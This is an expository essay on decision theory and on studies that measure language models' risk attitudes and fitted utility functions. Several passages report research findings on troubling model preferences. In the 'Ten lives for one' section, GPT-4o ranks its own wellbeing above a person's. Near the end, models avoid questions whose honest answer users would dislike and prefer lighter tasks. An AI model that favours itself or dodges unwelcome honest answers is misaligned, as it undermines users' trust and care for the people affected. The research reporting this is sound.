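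The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Since the goals have no time limit, an agent that can't see where it is can wander at random until it happens to try the right action in the right place, and it may not notice when it achieves the goal. Only its first decision matters, and to make that decision well it must know the true probability. The theorem doesn't establish how such an agent could have learned this probability. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to the true states, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities.

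In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover something closer to what an agent that sees only part of its environment could learn, namely how its observations follow from one another. They assume the experimenter can repeatedly restart the environment and reproduce the same history, at least approximately.

### Competence in patches

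A single failure rate for all goals is a demanding assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect policy that never randomises and depends only on the goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This weakens the original result less than it seems to, because the original proof needs only about $n$ goals for each transition. It does suggest asking which parts of the environment an agent knows, instead of whether it knows the whole.

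Lu and colleagues check transitions one at a time. They tried this in a 625-cell maze with an agent that planned from incomplete experience. The agent reached a key and a door by nearly the shortest route when they were placed at transitions that had passed the check. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck going in circles.

Their check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. The original method doesn't, but it has a similar problem, because measuring an agent's failure rate requires knowing how often the best agent would succeed. In the ten-trip task with $k = 1$, a perfect robot succeeds only 62% of the time. Someone who saw that figure but knew nothing about the road could conclude only that the robot's failure rate was at most 38%. We can go badly wrong if we assume an agent is competent when it isn't. Lu and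 colleagues proved that for goals at which an agent does poorly, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as good.

The environment must also be small and stable, and it must allow the agent to recover from mistakes. The method examines every combination of cell, action and next cell separately, and the maze has almost two million of them. A language model's state is all the text so far, so there are too many possible states to list. The proof also relies on the agent being able to return and try again, so it doesn't apply to the traps that defeat AIXI, or to a robot that can't recover after driving into a river.

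### Information without a belief

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with the model or knows anything in a deeper sense. Suppose an engineer who knows the odds writes a list for the robot: flash if $k$ is 0 or 1, otherwise honk. We can recover the chance of a blockage from the robot's choices, but only the engineer knew that chance. The robot contains no probability and makes no prediction.

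A list becomes less plausible as the goals become more varied. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no memory could hold an entry for each, so an agent that handles new ones well must be working out its choices from something more compact. This argument about storage is a good reason to expect an internal model in a truly general agent, but it isn't part of the theorem. In *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal account of their own result, Harwood and colleagues say that information in an agent's actions probably has some counterpart inside the agent, but that this is far from showing the counterpart is a world model. A probability recovered from a language model's choices may also differ from the one it outputs when asked.

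Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but it assumes consistent preferences, whereas this one assumes competence. An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and be wrong about everything, because the axioms don't require its beliefs to match the facts. The robot that believes in a 40% chance of a blockage may be perfectly consistent, and Savage's method would recover the 40%. A low failure rate would rule that belief out. Savage also needs a preference between every pair of acts, while Richens and colleagues need only the agent's first choice for each goal. But they have to know what the agent is trying to do, which Savage infers.

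Like Savage's theorem, this one doesn't guarantee that the recovered probabilities are the agent's actual beliefs. In Savage's case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that real beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of preferences that fit the theory so well. That inference is riskier for a machine because, as with the list-following robot, its designer may have done the reasoning in advance.

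Richens and colleagues also describe a version that comes closer to measuring belief. It assumes that the agent has a world model and pursues its goals well *according to that model*, which may be false. We can then use the same questions to recover the agent's model, with the same bound on the error. For the mistaken robot, the result is about 40%. If we were right to assume that the robot has a model, we could compare that figure with a count of actual blockages and find that the robot needs better information about the road.

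## The same gambles put to people and to language models

If we know what an agent is trying to do, we can use its choices to work out what it believes. Experiments with gambles usually use choices to work out how the agent values the possible outcomes instead. The experimenter states the probabilities in the question, so mistaken beliefs should have little effect on the choices. Economists and psychologists have put such questions to people since the 1950s, and researchers now put them to language models.

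Turning down the gamble with the higher average payoff isn't a mistake in itself, as in the example of the cautious delivery robot. To show that someone violates expected utility theory, an experimenter needs at least two choices that no single utility function can explain.

### Allais's tickets and Ellsberg's urn

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

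| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it guarantees a million. Many of the same people then choose D, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

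Write $u(x)$ for the utility of winning $x$ million dollars. Choosing A over B means that

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Choosing D over C means $0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0)$. Subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides leaves $0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)$, the reverse of the earlier inequality. No utility function satisfies both, whatever attitude to risk it represents. The pattern violates the independence axiom, which requires us to ignore tickets 12–100 because they pay the same under both options. If you cover the last column of the table, the two choices are identical.

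One defence of the pattern is that drawing ticket 1 is worse after choosing B than after choosing D, because with B you gave up a certain million. If "nothing, with regret" counts as a separate outcome, a utility function can fit the pattern. But the theory then rules out much less, as in the money-pump debate.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns beliefs. In one version, one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and a second holds 50 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather draw from the first urn whether red or black wins the prize. By Savage's method, preferring the first urn when red wins implies that they think fewer than half the balls in the second are red, and preferring it when black wins implies that they think fewer than half are black. No probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences. This dislike of unknown odds is called ambiguity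 aversion.

### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory as a description of how people do choose, as opposed to how they should. People in this theory judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and they replace each probability with a decision weight. A common version uses a value function $v$ and a weighting function $w$:

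$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. If $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

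Take $\sigma = 0.88$, $\lambda = 2.25$ and $\gamma = 0.61$, close to the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A 10% chance of winning $25 gets a weight of 0.186, so the gamble has a value of $0.186 \times 25^{0.88} \approx 3.17$. A certain $3.70 has the same value, although the gamble pays only $2.50 on average. The table repeats the calculation for a 90% chance and for losses, using the same weights throughout.

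| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $25 | As good as a certain $3.70 (average $2.50) | As good as a certain $17 (average $22.50) |
| Lose $25 | As bad as a certain loss of $3.70 (average $2.50) | As bad as a certain loss of $17 (average $22.50) |

Someone with these preferences buys lottery tickets and insurance. They take risks for unlikely gains and to escape likely losses, and avoid risk otherwise. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. The loss parameter $\lambda$ cancels out when every outcome is a loss, but it matters for gambles that mix gains and losses. This person would accept a coin toss that could lose them $10 only if it could win them at least about $25.

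The weights also make Allais's pattern more likely. Lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by about 9 percentage points, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces the weight by about 1.

### Valuing boxes of money without any risk

People may show this pattern because they have unusual tastes or because they are bad at working out what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants put a dollar value on a set of 100 boxes, for example one in which 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive a hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is an error, whatever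 the participant's attitude to risk.

The fourfold pattern was about as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion also appeared where nobody could lose anything. People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors tended to show them strongly in lotteries. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because the options take effort to evaluate, which is similar to the resource-rational explanations of other biases.

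Critics who re-analysed the data found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Oprea answered that even in this group, the average valuation of mirrors was wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts for lotteries. Another critic accepted that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but thought that this supports prospect theory's account of risky choice. I don't think the numbers settle the dispute. The safest conclusion is that some people miscalculate, and some who calculate correctly still dislike the risk.

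A language model, like a person, may pass up the gamble with the highest average payoff because it is averse to risk or because it miscalculated.

### Three pairs of gambles, 20 models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, put the same gambles to 360 people and 20 language models. They used three pairs of gambles, each presented once as winnings and once as losses. The last two columns show what two coherent agents would choose when the sums are winnings. One maximizes its average payoff, and the other maximizes its average utility, which is the square root of what it wins.

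| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs | Payoff maximiser | Square-root agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | B |

The researchers asked each model every question ten times and recorded how often it chose each option. They correlated these rates, across all versions of the questions, with the choices of the payoff maximiser. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

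The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, were all below 0.5, and people were at 0.14. But the conversational models did not closely match people. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest match, with a correlation of only 0.42.

The other 13 models, all open and some saved partway through training, fell into the same two groups. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained for mathematics behaved like the payoff maximiser, but the standard version of the same size didn't. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference seems to arise in the first stage of fine-tuning, where a model imitates worked examples. The later stages had no systematic effect.

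The 0.14 figure is not a general score for human rationality. It comes from only three base pairs, which closely resemble classic ones that psychologists chose because people depart from the average payoff on them. The benchmark is also risk-neutral, which expected utility theory doesn't require. The square-root agent, for example, is coherent but disagrees with the payoff maximiser on two of the three pairs.

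We also can't determine people's risk attitudes from these data. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the answers, and both fitted about equally well. People's estimated $\sigma$ was 0.87 in one version, which is close to neutral, and 0.04 in the other, which is extreme caution.

### Order, wording and a list of past payoffs

Swapping the order of two options is a better test of rationality, because no sensible aim depends on which option comes first. The reasoning models made almost the same choices in either order, and people were fairly consistent, but the conversational models often changed their answers when the order changed. Asking for an explanation also changed the conversational models' choices more than the reasoning models' choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought a model's choices closer to the payoff maximiser's, but asking for a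 mathematical one often undid some of that gain.

The test of framing is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues counted a chooser as consistent if it reversed its choice when winnings became losses. A payoff maximiser always reverses, because the option that wins more on average also loses more on average. But a cautious agent facing the second pair takes a certain $3,500 over the gamble, and also takes a certain loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000, which is both riskier and worse on average. It scores zero on this pair because it doesn't reverse, even though a single utility function explains both choices. Someone who chooses as prospect theory predicts takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss, and so scores perfectly. This may partly explain why people did much better than the conversational models on this measure.

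Most of the questions listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of giving probabilities. Psychologists have known since the early 2000s that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they are told them.

With these lists, people moved towards the payoff maximiser, while all seven leading models moved away from it. The shift was modest for the leading reasoning models but large for the conversational ones and for most of the open reasoning models.

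A list of past payoffs, unlike a printed probability, tests how an agent forms its own belief about the odds. Short lists can mislead. An option that pays 10% of the time will show no payoff in about one in eight lists of 20 payoffs, and an agent that ignores the option after seeing such a list has made a reasonable choice on bad evidence. Many models came closer to the payoff maximiser with 100 past payoffs than with 20.

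### What written reasoning changed

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested small open models directly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. For completeness, they asked the same question with the options in both orders. For transitivity, they had the models compare each pair among three options, some of them moral, such as telling a lie to save a life. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble once and stayed with it. For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third lottery into both options reversed a preference.

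Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. The prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the evidence for these two axioms is weaker than for the other two. A model that follows this instruction and multiplies correctly will pass, whatever preferences it would have had without the instruction. The sample question for independence is also easier than Allais's choices, in which neither option is plainly better. It offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so the first option is plainly better.

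In other tests, which gave no such instruction, Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion when it reasoned before answering, and it chose a gamble over a guaranteed sum almost exactly when the gamble had the higher average payoff. People usually ask more to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy it, but Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average for a set of small household items and accept $5.17 to sell them. If it traded at those prices, a dealer could use it as a simple money pump, selling the model an item and buying it back for an average profit of $2.72 each time.

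Most of the models also chose the urn with known odds nearly every time, far more often than people do. This may be strong ambiguity aversion, as Tak and colleagues treat it, but only red balls won in their task. A model that considers the two urns equally good can pick either one, so always picking the known urn breaks no axiom. Ellsberg's contradiction appears only if the same chooser also prefers the known urn when black balls win.

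Emotional prompts shifted Qwen3-4B's choices in the same directions as emotions shift people's, but much further. When prompted to act as a frightened person, the model almost never gambled, and when prompted to act angry, it took gambles with a lower average payoff than the certain sum. Its written reasoning suggests why the shifts were so extreme. In several examples, it noted that the user wanted it to show fear and then worked out what a frightened person would choose. This looks more like a change of aim than a lapse in reasoning, since its choices suited the role it had inferred from the prompt.

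Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without instructions, by adding a pattern associated with fear or anger to the network's internal activity. The effects were smaller and less reliable, but more like those in people. Under induced fear, for instance, the model gambled less but still responded to how good the gamble was.

### Choosing a portfolio in one token

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that answered without reasoning and got a different result. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model's next token was its choice. For open models, the researchers read the network's score for each answer. For the others, they mostly repeated the question and counted the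 answers.

They summarised each model's attitude to risk with one number, $\beta$, in the formula

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent and $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation. A risk-neutral chooser has a $\beta$ of 0, and a cautious one has a positive $\beta$. Every model's was positive, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

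These small values of $\beta$ lead to different investments. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With Qwen 3's $\beta$ of 0.003, the first is worth 6.6 and the second 7.9, so the riskier one has the higher value. With GPT-4o's $\beta$ of 0.007, they are worth 4.8 and 2.4, so the safer one does.

The models' choices were orderly in some respects. No model favoured a portfolio that had both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. When two of a model's choices implied a third, the model made that third choice at least 95% of the time, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so 86% of the time. Buchanan and Foster calculated these figures after averaging over both orders of the options, which removes most of the effect of position.

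The raw answers depended heavily on position. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of their probability on one label, on average. This is harmless, because either answer leads to the same investment. But among the open models, position alone also determined 14% of the choices in which a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal value.

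Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the first two. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster score the violation from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the odds changed threefold, enough to turn a 60% preference into 82%. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model.

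### Why one study found caution and another didn't

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan and Foster didn't test any reasoning models, and the models without reasoning in Ge and colleagues' experiment didn't follow the average payoff either. A model that must answer in one token can't write out a calculation, so it has to rely on whatever association the question triggers.

The questions also differ in whether they state the average. Someone offered a 33% chance of $100 is likely to multiply the two numbers to get the average payoff. A portfolio's expected return is already an average, so a risk-neutral chooser would only need to pick the larger number. The models didn't do this, perhaps because so much financial writing treats a high standard deviation as something investors need to be paid for.

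Answering in a single token can't be the whole explanation. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller open models explain their reasoning before answering, all four remained risk-averse, and the effect of position grew. The fitted chance that the smaller Llama model picks the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 54% to 93%. None of the four was among the strong reasoning models that closely followed the average payoff, so giving those models the portfolios would settle the matter.

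Some of the measured caution also depends on how the portfolios are presented. When the researchers put the same portfolios in a compact table, the smaller Llama model's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. The Llama model's measured caution is therefore a poor guide to how it will choose in other settings.

### Installing a risk attitude

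A developer can also choose the attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model towards two target values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference in value that the target implied, then trained the model until the gap between its scores for the two answers was proportional to that difference. Extra training terms penalised it for favouring a position or for changing its odds when a worse option appeared.

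On portfolios that the network hadn't seen in training, the measured values were 0.00009 and 0.0046. The bias towards one position also almost vanished, so it was not a fixed feature of the model.

However, the new portfolios came in the same format as the training ones, so the model might still behave like the CoinRun agent when the setting changes. A client who wanted a cautious adviser would need to test the fine-tuned model on decisions without a stated standard deviation, such as those about insurance and loans.

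## Language models asked to rank outcomes

Researchers have asked language models to compare outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. If a model's answers fit a single utility function, that function might show what the model would pursue if it could. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such functions to 23 models from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that value systems "have already emerged" in AI. They relied mainly on stated preferences, and the models did not receive the outcomes they chose, so the fit alone can't establish that a model would act to get what it ranks highest.

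### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive $500,000" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually repeated each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders because models often favour one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked which pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that it had rarely compared.

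No model answered with perfect consistency, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for noise. It treats the utility of each outcome as a number that varies from one choice to the next, around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation, or spread, of $\sigma$. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks $x$ over $y$ is then

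$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$.

Suppose the discovery of a new species has a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.6, and a kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.5, and the square root of the sum of the squared spreads is 1, so the model picks the new species with probability $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. If both spreads were half as large, it would pick the new species 84% of the time. The fitting program finds the means and spreads that best match the recorded percentages. The researchers then check how well these numbers predict choices left out of the fit.

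Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gap between two outcomes by asking what gamble the agent would accept in exchange. Here the gap depends instead on how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other. Someone may always take $1,001 over $1,000 even if the extra dollar means almost nothing to them. Researchers therefore need to test whether the fitted numbers also work as utilities for gambles.

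### Few cycles, and lotteries near their average

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The researchers drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The utilities fitted to larger models' choices were also better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

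The researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The difference between the two shrank as models did better on a test of general knowledge. It also shrank when the question left the odds unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

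Models also assigned higher utility to some situations because of what they lead to. The researchers tested 20 small scenarios in which some situations made a good result more likely than others did. For example, hard work makes a promotion more likely. The larger models' utilities for these situations roughly matched the chances that they would lead to the good result. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

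In another test, the researchers replaced the two-way choice with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing from a long list, but the utilities failed to predict almost 40% of the answers, and the test measured only stated choices.

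Models chose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum $n$ months away is worth $1/(1+kn)$ of the same sum now. People tend to discount the future this way too. With $k = 0.1$, $1,000 is worth $455 if it arrives in a year and $143 if it arrives in five. A constant monthly discount rate that gave the same one-year value would make the five-year value only $19.

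A hyperbolic discounter can rank outcomes consistently today and later reverse its plans. With $k = 0.1$ per month, $105 in 13 months is worth slightly more today than $100 in 12 months (about $45.70 against $45.50). If the agent applies the same curve from the new date a year later, it prefers $100 immediately, because $105 a month away is then worth only about $95.50. The finding therefore suggests that GPT-4o resembles a person more closely, but not that it is closer to an ideal agent.

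### Indifference and the letter A

Even the leading models sometimes gave the same letter when the two options were swapped. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o answers "A" when it is indifferent. Counting such cases as 50–50 made the utilities fit better across many models. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio results are consistent with this interpretation, since position mattered most when the two portfolios were about equally good.

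The same behaviour could come from a gap in the model's preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Adding a single dollar to the $3,000 would help tell a gap from indifference, but sums as far apart as $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 can't. The fitted model can't represent a gap because it places every outcome on one scale. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although their forced choices would hide any gaps.

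### Ten lives for one

The most disturbing results concern trade-offs. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b,$$

where $N$ is the number of people saved. They then looked for the numbers of people at which two curves give the same utility.

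Small differences in choice become large differences in the rate because the calculation undoes a logarithm. As an invented example, suppose $a$ is 0.5 for both countries and every outcome has a spread of 1. The arithmetic is the same for real figures.

| How often the model saves one person from country X over one from country Y | Gap in utility | People from Y who count as much as one from X |
|---|---|---|
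| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 58% | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 66% | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 79% | 1.15 | 10 |

If a new wording lowered the first figure from 79% to 66%, X would still rank ahead of Y, but the rate would fall by two thirds. The original question didn't specify that the people in the other option would die, so a model could read it as asking which piece of news is more welcome. When one critic added this detail to the prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the models showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

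Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording mattered. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long passages of unrelated software logs, but the model's task was the same in all of these tests.

### The same choice inside a news article

In practice, a model usually chooses between outcomes in the middle of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare every pair among 50 outcomes. In four versions of the prompt, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that it had to choose between two outcomes to complete it. A fifth version included no task. The models could reason briefly before answering.

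The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The human-life and animal outcomes moved most, and world events moved least. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region. It did so for none of the regions when it had no task or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

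Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If a saved life has a utility of 4 and a million dollars has a utility of 2, the rate is 2. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio overstates the usual shift because it compares the two extremes out of five, and some of it must be noise. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of about 1.55, which is still too much to support a single price for a life.

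Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. More capable models may therefore rank outcomes more consistently within one setting but vary more between settings. This variation could be a skill rather than a fault, because a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what such a post would favour, much as a speechwriter argues for different priorities for different clients. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences shift or only its idea of what the user expects. In either case, a utility function fitted to questions asked without context is a poor guide to what the model will choose in a news article.

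Another way to test a fit is to change the outcomes themselves step by step. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) arranges related statements in 100 "ladders" and compares each step with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should pick a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. By this test, current models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and coherence seemed to depend more on whether a model reasoned than on its size.

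### Two ways to price a hotel room

Many applications need amounts, not just a ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers in dollars fit one utility function. They gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first kind, the models had to state the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they were given two items with their prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

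Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for room X, which costs $200, and up to $380 for room Y, which costs $250. X leaves the user $100 better off, and Y $130 better off. The hotel could therefore add $30 to the price of Y before the user stopped preferring it, and the model should give that figure when asked directly.

Ford and colleagues used a program to search for dollar values that would reproduce the average answers, allowing any value for each item. For five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no such values existed for any of the nine sets of questions. For the sixth model, none existed for some of the sets. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotel rooms. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite choices in 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model.

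The amounts are estimates of what somebody else would pay, so the result doesn't refute the claim that models have coherent values of their own. It does show that ordering outcomes well doesn't guarantee consistent amounts. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent. Ford and colleagues used no human data, and people might fail the test too.

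### Working for a preferred outcome

A ranking shows which of two outcomes an agent picks when asked, but not whether the agent has a motive to bring that outcome about. An agent has a motive if it will do something it wouldn't otherwise do to bring about the outcome. For example, a wine judge can rank 500 wines with almost no contradictions and not want to drink any of them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for motives in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted each model's utilities for saving people of different religions or nationalities, for saving animals of different species, and for various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of unseen choices, so the rankings were as orderly as those Mazeika and colleagues had found.

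The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models picked the better text without knowing which outcome was at stake. The researchers used the same method to compare other prompts. Seven models and four tasks gave 28 combinations.

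| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the side expected to do better | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without a direct request for effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 51.2% estimate has an uncertainty range of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the preferred outcome is small. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes made no difference.

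An agent that wanted the outcome would make an extra effort whenever the expected gain in utility exceeded the disutility of the effort. Suppose the effort raises a text's chance of winning from 50% to 77%, about the effect of a direct request. The expected gain is then 0.27 times the utility of the prize. If both prizes justified the effort, the two texts would be equally good, as observed, but both should also beat a text written for no prize. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

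The direct requests showed that the models could have written better, and letting them reason first didn't improve the essays. They may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case the problem lies in their beliefs rather than their aims. But the promised outcome did affect their writing when it was harmful. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause. That suggests the models took the sponsor's plans into account, but developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and the mere mention of it may have been enough to weaken the writing.

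### The case for taking the rankings seriously

Mazeika and colleagues could reply that effort is a poor test of a model's preferences. A good translator works as hard for a client they dislike as for one they admire, and training rewards models for doing every task well. A model's preferences could still affect its choices and advice. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks.

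A model's ranking can also do harm even if the model isn't trying to achieve anything. If a hospital used a model to decide which patients to treat first, a stable preference for one nationality would lead to deaths. The hospital would need to test the model on triage decisions, however, because the results on context suggest that answers to questions asked without context may not carry over to them.

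Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the description. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. This makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of the two-letter format, but a model could store information about how good an outcome is without using it to decide how hard to work.

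The best later support comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 models chose between two tasks and then started the one they had chosen. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting words or inventing metaphors. Others were between two questions to answer, or between pieces of professional work from different industries. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes.

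Some of these preferences are hard to explain as something developers wanted. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. They almost always preferred questions designed to draw out the kind of text they write when told to write anything they like. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure-seeking", but a model might also pick such a question because the answer is the text it is most likely to produce anyway.

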